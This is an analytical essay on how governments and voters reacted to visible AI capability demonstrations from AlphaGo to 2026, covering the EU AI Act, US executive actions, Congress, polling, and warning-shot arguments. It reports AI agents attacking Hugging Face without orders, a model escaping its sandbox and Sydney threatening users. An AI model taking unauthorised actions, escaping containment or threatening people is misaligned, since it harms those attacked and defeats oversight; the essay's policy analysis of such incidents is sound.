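In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one. Many experts had expected this to take another decade. In May 2017 a stronger version won all three games against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in China. That July, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

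China's government had probably started work on its national AI plan before AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, because it published the plan only a few weeks after the match. Chinese ministries had also issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, only two months after Lee Sedol's defeat, and a 2015 policy on internet industries already covered AI. The White House published its own AI strategy in October 2016, which gave Chinese officials another reason to want one. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google's Chinese business, nevertheless called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment" in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), and many people have repeated the phrase.

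The most direct evidence that AlphaGo influenced China's AI plan comes from two professors who had advised the government on AI. They told The New York Times in 2017 that Lee Sedol's defeat by the program had made a deep impression on politicians. So AlphaGo probably raised the plan's priority, and perhaps its ambition, but China would quite likely have had a plan anyway.

The evidence is stronger for South Korea, where Lee Sedol is a national hero. Two days after his match against AlphaGo ended, the government announced about 1 trillion won ($860 million) for AI research over five years, including a new research institute. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have learned how important AI was before it was too late. But officials had reportedly been planning the institute before the match.

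Both governments responded to AlphaGo's win at Go by trying to build AI faster, as the United States had done with rockets after Sputnik. Hardly anyone proposed restricting AI in response.

### ChatGPT and the rules of 2023

The European Union was already writing its AI Act when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, with rules that depended on how people would use a system. Such rules are hard to apply to a language model because people can use it for almost anything. National governments had noticed this problem before ChatGPT's release. The draft they adopted on 6 December, too soon to be a response to ChatGPT, had an article on general-purpose AI but left the duties to be decided later.

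ChatGPT seems to have led European lawmakers to go further in regulating AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on developers of the models behind such tools. France, Germany and Italy tried that November to replace those duties with codes of conduct, but the final agreement in December kept binding rules. Developers have to document their general-purpose models. If they train one with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the law presumes they also have to assess its serious risks and report serious incidents.

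In the United States, President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had been impressed by seeing fake images of himself and hearing how AI can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI, which Reed said gave him plenty more to worry about. If Reed is right, fiction added to Biden's concern about AI, an effect Sutskever expects real systems to have on people.

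Britain's AI Safety Summit began two days later at Bletchley Park, where Apollo Research gave its insider-trading demonstration. The United States, China, the EU and 26 other countries signed a declaration saying that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration was not binding, but Britain and the United States each set up a safety institute to test new models with the developers' consent.

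| Measure | What existed before ChatGPT | What came afterwards | Position at the end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | A draft article without detailed duties | Binding duties, stricter for the largest models | In effect since August 2025 |
| US executive order | Work on a voluntary risk framework, under a 2020 law | Compulsory reports on the largest training runs | Repealed in January 2025 |
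| Bletchley declaration | Older, general principles on AI | A shared statement about catastrophic harm | Later summits put less weight on safety |
| Safety institutes | Nothing similar | Government tests by agreement with developers | Still operating under new names |

The US Congress paid a lot of attention to AI in 2023 but passed no comprehensive law. Senate leader Chuck Schumer organised nine closed-door forums, where technology executives and others briefed senators. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that the resulting report stressed new funding and said little about safeguards. Bills on deceptive election material and high-risk AI then stalled despite support from both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away. Hickok and Rotenberg think secrecy also contributed, because the public never learned why anyone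 needed to act. They aren't neutral, since they had objected to the closed meetings from the start. It is also unclear whether open hearings would have won more votes.

### The retreat of 2025

President Trump repealed Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later, governments met in Paris for a summit now called the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told them that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month, and in June the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

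The Paris summit produced no more than the Bletchley summit did, even though AI had become much more capable in between, so governments do not simply become more cautious as AI becomes more powerful. An American election explains much of the change between the two summits. A capability demonstration may explain some of the rest. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and many American politicians took it as a reason to go faster. The EU kept its rules for general-purpose models, which suggests that a measure is harder to drop once it is law than when it depends on one president's signature.

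Americans' concern about AI rose in the months after ChatGPT's release, then levelled off. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited. The figure was 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and 52% by August 2023. It was 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025.

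A 14-point rise in eight months is too large to be chance, and it is probably the best evidence that ChatGPT changed public opinion. It isn't proof, because well-known researchers also published open letters in the spring of 2023 calling for a pause and warning of extinction, which may also have raised concern. The next two years fit Sutskever's theory less well. Models improved greatly and far more people used them, yet concern did not rise. Perhaps people got used to AI, as Sutskever said they do, or those still unconcerned in 2023 were harder to worry.

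### What governments did after the incidents of 2026

Many politicians responded most visibly to one person's warning, eight weeks after the July attack on Hugging Face. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to The Big Picture's *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026), at least 22 elected leaders, mostly Democrats, replied within 24 hours with calls for legislation. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois published an agenda for reining AI in.

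The next day, Governor Gavin Newsom of California announced "first-in-the-nation AI safeguards", including two bills he had signed. California's legislature finishes passing bills at the end of August in election years, so it must have approved both before Coxon resigned. His warning may have affected when Newsom made the announcement, but it can't have caused the legislature to pass the bills.

California had also regulated frontier developers before any of the 2026 incidents. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and protects employees who report dangers. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California now carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in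 the country and abroad. The law is a modest example of preparation without a warning shot, since publishing a plan is much less demanding than delaying a model.

At the federal level, Trump opposed slowing AI down, arguing that China would gain an advantage (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). He also reportedly sees the industry as driving the stock market (CityNews, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). He has called warnings about AI a "hoax" (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

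The argument about China is a serious objection to the United States slowing down alone, but a weaker one to a joint slowdown. Trump's own chip policy also fits poorly with the argument. In December 2025 his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May the administration had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then.

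Trump chose the voluntary accord of 29 September, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", instead of a law. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls, and concludes that the country is sticking to self-regulation. Seven AI companies had also made voluntary promises at the White House in July 2023, including outside testing of their models, and the federal government was still asking for promises after three years of progress and several break-ins.

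The incidents did shape what it asked for. CNA reported that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and to set up controls so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The quoted wording nearly describes what went wrong in July.

Two other responses also mainly involved talking. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The announcement did not limit what either country may build. In early October, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

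Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton that month asking for a national strategy on AI safety and cyberdefence. They wrote again in November. Greig and Smalley (2026) report in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* that the senators wanted the task force to speed up AI tools that find and fix software flaws, set security standards for autonomous agents, and start a "grand challenge" to shorten the time between discovering a flaw and protecting people from it. Clayton had not commented on the November letter when the article appeared.

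### Congress from September to December

Coxon's resignation and the developers' calls for a slower pace seemed to create an opportunity for new policy, and some proposals were ready. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had introduced a bill on frontier models in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the next week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

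Everett and Gold reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) that by 16 September, Congress had essentially no chance left of passing an AI law before the midterm elections. The House was in recess until November, and many Democrats refused to override state laws, though some supporters of a national law thought any compromise would have to do so. By 9 October, new proposals ranged from a jobs programme to a ban on superintelligence, but Hashim and Irwin expected none to pass that year (*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

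Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. By early December there were three serious bills on frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee testing, and the government could block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test the models | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
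| SAFE AI Act (a draft with sponsors from both parties) | Government evaluators working inside companies | Could limit how fast developers increase capabilities; most of it would start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

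None of the three would override stronger state laws, a large change from the Senate's September draft. The election probably explains the change better than anything an AI system did in those months, because many of the Democrats about to take control had objected to overriding the states.

Hashim and colleagues remark that the MONITOR Act would in effect make the Trump administration's current approach to new models official. If so, the administration has more influence over releases than one would expect from a voluntary accord, but without a law it can drop that approach at any time.

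Politicians from both parties moved from general worry to detailed bills in about three months, which is fast for Congress. But in late November, after three years of discussion, Senator John Hickenlooper said, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything" (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

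### What Americans told pollsters

Four national polls from September and October 2026 asked about the pace of AI or its regulation. They appear in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

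| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Margin of error | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 | ±2.5 points | Very few want to stop AI completely; people prefer to slow it down |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days ending 20 September | 1,277 | ±3 | 55% say slowing AI development would be good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | ±2.9 | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
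| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | ±2 | About two thirds say the federal government does too little to regulate AI; 22% say about the right amount |

The polls consistently show that Americans, including many supporters of the president, want more caution on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast. In the ABC poll, 54% of Republicans wanted more regulation. But neither party benefits much from this concern. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and 31% approved of how Trump was handling it.

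These results describe opinion after the incidents, but they can't show by themselves that the incidents changed it. On a question Reuters/Ipsos had asked several times since March, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives a margin of error of 3 points for the September figure. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin for the difference is about 4 points (3 × √2 ≈ 4.2), so the rise could easily be chance. Even a real rise wouldn't measure the effect of the attack on Hugging Face, which happened before the August poll.

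A survey from before the incidents suggests that much of the demand for caution already existed. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw pairs of imaginary regulations with randomly varied features and chose one from each pair. For example, one regulation might put safety first, leave enforcement to companies and apply in one country, while the other put innovation first. This design measures how much each feature matters to people without asking them directly.

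People chose regulations that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other two features. The preference was strong in the United States but too small to be statistically clear in China. It was also stronger among people who thought AI was risky or unpredictable. Respondents with more education, higher incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared somewhat less about safety. If politicians resemble that group, they may underestimate how much voters care about safety.

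### Slowing down and staying ahead of China

CBS News found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China, although they also prefer to slow AI down. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people which was more important, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. AP-NORC asked people to rate goals separately, and about 80% said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China.

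Some people who want a slowdown also want to stay ahead, but most give up staying ahead when they have to choose. In AP-NORC's totals, 64% think AI is moving too fast and about 47% think competing with China is highly important, so at least 11% must hold both views (64 + 47 − 100 = 11), and the true figure is probably much higher. By the same reasoning, at least 28% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll must both welcome a slowdown and put safety first (55 + 73 − 100 = 28).

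The two wishes are compatible if the United States is far enough ahead to slow down without losing its lead, or if China slows down too. An agreement with China would satisfy both wishes, but Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans had no clear preference between national and international regulation, and that Chinese respondents preferred national rules. Politicians on either side of the slowdown debate can therefore cite a poll answer that supports their position.

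### Which events people were responding to

The Hugging Face attack, the release of GPT-6 Astra, Coxon's resignation and the developers' calls for a slower pace all happened within about nine weeks, before the autumn polls. No national poll taken afterward could separate the effects of these events. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of people had followed the news about the developers' calls.

In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33% that it would cause human extinction. AI had just been in the news for hacking, so people would be expected to rank the risks in this order if they judged them by the examples they remember. But the fear about jobs is much older. CBS News notes that it appeared in its earlier polls too, and that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about AI in general.

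Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, is only one person, but he had no trouble imagining the danger AI posed to his job. He told the Associated Press that he could "just see" a line of driverless trucks running up and down the motorway all day and night. When he talked about AI that kills people, he brought up *The Terminator*.

People's concern about AI does not seem to come mainly from their own experience of it. In the ABC poll, 50% thought AI was good for them personally, but only 42% thought it was good for society. If using AI made people worried, the first figure should be the lower one. Many of them have a useful assistant at home and read about attacks and job losses in the news, so what they read about AI may worry them more than using it does.

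Opposition to data centres is separate from fear of powerful AI, though the two are easy to confuse. In one exit poll, 56% of midterm voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two, so we can't tell which mattered. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their community. When respondents explained their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% higher bills, while 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Most of these reasons would apply equally to a large factory that used a lot of water and electricity.

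This dispute led to much of the binding action of 2026. Voters approved 40 of 41 state and local ballot measures to limit data centres and related facilities, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine and an outright ban in Ohio. Such measures might slow AI a little by making computing power more expensive, but developers can build elsewhere, and the measures don't prevent a model from escaping its sandbox. Similarly, Congress's push for stricter limits on chip exports in late 2026 gained strength from a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, though the scandal had little to do with AI's capabilities.

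AI's capabilities had their most direct effect in computer security. By November, AI scanners were finding software flaws faster than organisations could fix them. Clayton said recent outages at banks, technology companies and airlines happened because institutions were taking systems down to repair such flaws, though the homeland security secretary blamed ageing computers. In early December, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed new findings about encryption, the National Security Agency urged organisations to upgrade their encryption immediately, although the White House said the discoveries were not "an immediate and widespread threat".

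If Clayton is right about the outages, these repairs are probably the clearest case of people preparing because they had seen what AI could do. The repairs disrupted services, and organisations made many of them before anyone had exploited the flaws. But each organisation was protecting itself against a familiar kind of attack, and already employed staff to install repairs.

Coxon's resignation suggests that a trusted witness can sometimes prompt a more visible response from politicians than an event does. This would fit the Forecasting Research Institute's study, in which forecasters expected to learn most from people like themselves changing their minds. The comparison with the July attack isn't entirely fair, because Congress is usually away in August and the attack was one of the reasons Coxon resigned. Replying on social media also takes little effort, so the 22 replies are evidence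 of little more than attention.

### How Sutskever's second prediction did

The prediction was correct about the public, but it was already mostly true when he made it in November 2025. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI that June, and a month after his interview, people in most of the countries Lundgren and Tallberg studied preferred safety to innovation. The Pew series suggests that visible AI can raise concern sharply once. There is no good evidence yet that the incidents of 2026 raised it again, although they may have turned a general worry into a voting issue.

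The prediction was only partly correct about governments. Many legislators now want to act, and some have written strong bills. But who held office made more difference than how powerful AI looked. In 2023, when AI was much weaker and there had been no break-ins, an American president ordered developers to report their largest training runs. In 2026, after AI agents had attacked real companies, his successor asked for voluntary promises.

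That will still be true in January. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, and most bills need 60 votes there. If Trump vetoes a bill, Congress can override him only with a two-thirds vote in each house. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican members of the House. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes protection against higher electricity costs from data centres, so two-thirds majorities are possible on some AI issues. No bill on frontier models had come close to one.

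## Whether waiting for visible evidence leaves enough time

Most of the strong responses to AI in 2026 came after something had gone wrong. Responding afterwards was soon enough in July, because the attack on Hugging Face did limited damage. With a much more dangerous system, waiting for a warning would leave enough time only if people recognised the warning and finished responding before that system existed.

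### The argument that no alarm will sound

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people who wait for a clear sign of AGI will never get one. He began with an experiment from Latane and Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. The researchers also tested eight groups of three real students. If the students had acted independently, someone would have reported the smoke in about 98% of such groups (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98), but five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

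Yudkowsky argues that people stay because each of them tries to look calm while checking how the others react, so they all see calm faces. A fire alarm gets people to leave because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it too. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but nobody looks foolish for leaving when one sounds.

Yudkowsky expected AI to show many signs of progress but no clear signal that would get people to agree it was time to act. People can say after any AI achievement that the task was easier than it had looked, as many did after Deep Blue won at chess. Even the people closest to a breakthrough can fail to see how near it is. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.

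The essay also gives a reason to doubt Sutskever's idea that developers will become careful once AI feels powerful to them. Yudkowsky noted that leading researchers cited the difficulty of their own work as a reason to think AGI was far away. But companies pay those researchers to do things that are barely possible, so the work will feel difficult however capable AI becomes. Anyone who waits for it to stop feeling difficult will probably not act "until after it's essentially over", a phrase from the essay quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

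Katja Grace (2021) of AI Impacts agreed that people hide their fear, but doubted that they need an alarm. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. Grace thought that groups usually come to take a danger seriously over time, as evidence builds up and people discuss it. A few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for the next person to speak. She accepted that this process is slower than it should be.

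A study of public conflicts caught on video partly supports her. Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular beliefs, reports that at least one bystander intervened about 90% of the time, and more often when more people were present. This is consistent with the smoke experiment, because in a crowd of 20, someone will step in about 90% of the time even if each person has only an 11% chance of stepping in (1 − 0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.90). A fight is also easier to recognise than smoke that might be steam.

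Events since 2022 fit Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's strongest claim, that people would never be able to call AGI imminent without fear of looking stupid. Within months of ChatGPT's release, well-known researchers were publicly warning of extinction. By September 2026, the heads of the largest developers were calling for a slower pace.

But Yudkowsky was right that people would keep disagreeing about the signs. Three years after ChatGPT's release, Marcus (2025), in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, still denied that such models would lead to AGI. People also disagreed about the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) recalled that some security experts had expected policymakers to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", and asked whether this was it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*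 (2026) called the attack a "warning shot" for the world. But Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, reports that critics blamed many of the year's incidents on security lapses at the companies. Two days after OpenAI admitted its part, Willison (2026), in *The first known runaway AI agent*, shared a commentary whose title asked whether the incident was "a very bad marketing stunt".

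The smoke experiment also leaves out the larger risks of acting. A student who walks out of a smoky room risks only a little embarrassment, but a developer that stops training may lose its lead, and a government that makes it stop may worry about falling behind a rival. By late 2026 many executives were no longer embarrassed to call AI dangerous, but they still had not agreed on any shared limit, and an alarm that everyone heard would not have solved that problem.

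### Forty-four months

The European Union could begin enforcing its rules for general-purpose AI models in August 2026, about 44 months after ChatGPT's release. In the 36 months from March 2023 to March 2026, METR's time horizon for the best systems rose more than 270-fold, from 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours.

This comparison exaggerates how far governments lag behind AI. A 270-fold increase on mostly software tasks does not make AI 270 times as dangerous. The EU's duties applied for a year before enforcement began, and lawmakers chose that delay. The law also covers any later model trained with enough computing power, so lawmakers don't need to pass it again for each new model. Other responses were much faster. President Biden's order came 11 months after ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI paused some of its training the same day a model escaped in September 2026.

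Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous in some way when its time horizon reaches one working month, about 167 hours. The table shows how early a warning would have to come, given as the longest time horizon at which people could start to respond and still finish before AI reaches that point.

| Response | Time needed | If the horizon doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
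| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As fast as Biden's order | 11 months | 25 hours | 56 hours |
| As slow as EU enforcement | 44 months | 5 minutes | 2 hours |

At the faster rate, the horizon doubles 11 times in 44 months and grows about 2,000-fold (2¹¹ = 2,048). Legislators who needed 44 months would have to start when the best system was about as capable as GPT-4, which few of them would have found frightening enough to act on. A president who needed only 11 months could wait until the horizon reached 25 hours, but METR can't reliably measure horizons that long, so people might not notice when AI got there.

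Nobody knows which time horizon would be dangerous, or whether progress will continue at this rate. Still, the calculation suggests that waiting for visible evidence is much riskier for laws and treaties than for steps a company or president can take alone. But those steps may be the easiest to undo, as with Biden's order.

### Getting used to the warnings

More visible evidence does not always make people more careful. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a search assistant known by its code name, Sydney, which sometimes threatened its users. Gwern's *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* recounts that people found the threats funny because Sydney could not carry them out, and that they made memes about them and set them to music. Microsoft kept patching the program. By August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen was posting "FREE SYDNEY", and similar behaviour from a newer model surprised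 hardly anyone.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, writes that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". A warning shot by definition stops short of disaster, so one observer can see a narrow escape where another sees proof that the danger was exaggerated. An AI's early attempt to manipulate someone will probably also be clumsy, like a small child's threat. Adults laugh at the child because they know that nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but they have no such experience with AI.

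A serious problem for gradual deployment is that people may never be surprised enough to reconsider if each model is only slightly more alarming than the last. Even people who worry about AI can stop reacting. After the attack on Hugging Face, one of them wrote that it had barely affected them emotionally because it was so easy to predict.

But Gwern's account is too pessimistic about near misses in general. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses and investigate them even when nobody is hurt, so safety doesn't depend on public shock. AI has only the beginnings of such a system. Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that OpenAI did not have to publish as much as it did about the July attack. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law required OpenAI to report the attack but may not cover future ones.

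### Telling rivals what is possible

A demonstration also informs competitors. Sutskever told Patel that when one company does something new, others learn it can be done, which "is information", and try to work out how. Suppose a method would cost $1 billion to develop and earn $5 billion if it worked. A company that gives it a 10% chance expects to earn only $500 million, so it won't try. If a rival then shows that the method works, even without revealing how, and the company raises its estimate to 80%, it expects to earn $4 billion and the project becomes worth starting.

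Franck's group saw this danger in 1945, when they advised against even a harmless test of the atomic bomb if international control looked unlikely. Something similar seems to have happened with AI models trained to reason at length before they answer. OpenAI previewed the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024 and hid most of its reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, but o1 made investing in it much less risky.

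A private demonstration for officials would reveal less to rivals, but it wouldn't attract the public attention that Sutskever wants. How much a public demonstration speeds up rivals depends on what they already believe. In 2026 every frontier developer already believed more capable models were possible, so they probably learned less from another impressive release than they had from o1. They could learn a lot from a demonstration of an entirely new method, which Sutskever hopes to find.

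### Learning the wrong lesson

People can also agree that an event was serious but misunderstand its cause. A campaigner for a pause in AI development imagined an AI system that deliberately causes deaths in intensive care units. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a software update. By the time investigators find the common cause, much of the public has settled on another explanation or stopped following the story.

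In July 2026 the cause became known within days, but people drew different lessons from it. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that self-serving hype about an AI going rogue was steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. One proposal, described in The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*, would let the Department of Homeland Security slow down or shut off a model during a "loss-of-control scenario". Hugging Face's chief executive was ambivalent about this proposal, but wanted companies to be required to report attacks by AI agents publicly. His priority seems right, because a shutdown power is of little use until officials know which model to shut down, and OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

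Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself, so it turned to Chinese ones. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, frustration about this led Nvidia to launch an alliance of more than 40 organisations that promised to share open security tools. These tools should help future victims defend themselves, but they don't address why the agents attacked.

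The attack needed both a gap in OpenAI's defences and agents that would exploit it, so a regulator who dealt with only one of these would leave the other in place for the next, more capable model. Klonick is right that a story about an escaped machine can distract people from bad security, but it would also be a mistake to treat the attack only as bad security.

### Whether to act before there is proof

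If visible evidence may come late or mislead people, governments could act without it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) make the best case for doing so in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that a government that demands too much evidence before acting will find it harder to get any.

Waiting for visible evidence is risky partly because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining the behaviour of its chatbot Sydney. AI researchers mostly study harms that are easy to measure, and many of them work for, or have taken money from, the companies that regulation would affect. A danger that has never happened leaves no record, and a good record can be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times without disaster, which helped lead engineers to neglect the warnings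 before its tenth launch.

Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more evidence. That history is a good reason to ask who benefits from waiting, but it doesn't show that a particular call for evidence is wrong. Scientists had strong evidence by the mid-1960s that smoking killed people, whereas nobody has comparable evidence that AI will cause extinction.

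By contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the risk from AGI are not meaningful, because there is no past data to check them against. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but no one has such a record for AGI. They therefore think that governments should not commit to burdensome restrictions on the basis of these estimates.

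The gap between the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study supports their doubts. A policy that cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth would lower it by 0.01 percentage points if the sceptics' estimate of 0.1% is right, and by 2.5 points if the worried group's estimate of 25% is right. A government could therefore justify very different levels of spending depending on which estimate it chose.

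But a risk can be large even when estimates of it are unreliable. A government that does nothing is guessing too, because it assumes the danger is small or far away. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against measures that would give up a lot for nothing if the danger turned out to be imaginary, such as a long halt to AI research, and weak against measures worth having anyway, such as better computer security.

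Governments that act early may adopt useless measures, but waiting may leave people unprotected. The International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this an "evidence dilemma". In July 2025 twenty AI policy researchers, including Narayanan, proposed to ease the dilemma by using policy to produce the missing evidence. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, and monitor harms after release. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who can lose their accounts or face legal action for trying to get past a model's safeguards, even if they aim to report a flaw.

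Casper and colleagues had criticised an earlier article by most of the same researchers as too vague, and complained that five of its seventeen authors had not disclosed ties to industry. The 2025 version is more specific and lists such ties. Its recommendations overlap a good deal with Casper and colleagues' 15 policy goals, which include registering advanced models, outside assessments and protection for employees who report dangers. The two sides largely agree on inexpensive measures that would give governments more information. They still disagree about whether to restrict development before the evidence arrives. Better monitoring can't fully settle that disagreement, because it can't cover systems that don't exist yet.

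### Deciding the response in advance

The same twenty researchers also suggested that governments decide now what they will do if particular evidence appears. Frontier developers had already adopted a version of this, in which a developer names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and commits to certain safeguards if a model has it. People who disagree about timing can still agree on a response. Someone who thinks AI is 30 years from being able to attack a power grid gives up very little by promising to act if it becomes able to.

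Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified the safeguards and security controls that such a model needs.

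OpenAI had therefore decided to stop without deciding what would let it start again. That left the hardest part of the plan until the company had a very valuable model and a strong reason to release it. The experiment with hungry office workers suggests that people are bad at predicting how they will behave when their situation changes in this way.

After the July attack, it was unclear whether the threshold had been crossed. Only OpenAI had the authority to decide, and it did not answer when Platformer asked whether the incident met the Critical standard. On one reading it did, because agents had planned and carried out an attack that nobody ordered. But the definition requires well-defended targets, and according to commentary that Willison shared, Hugging Face is unusually exposed because its business involves running code and models that strangers upload.

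OpenAI treated its next major model more strictly. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level, and it paused whatever internal work on the model did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full abilities.

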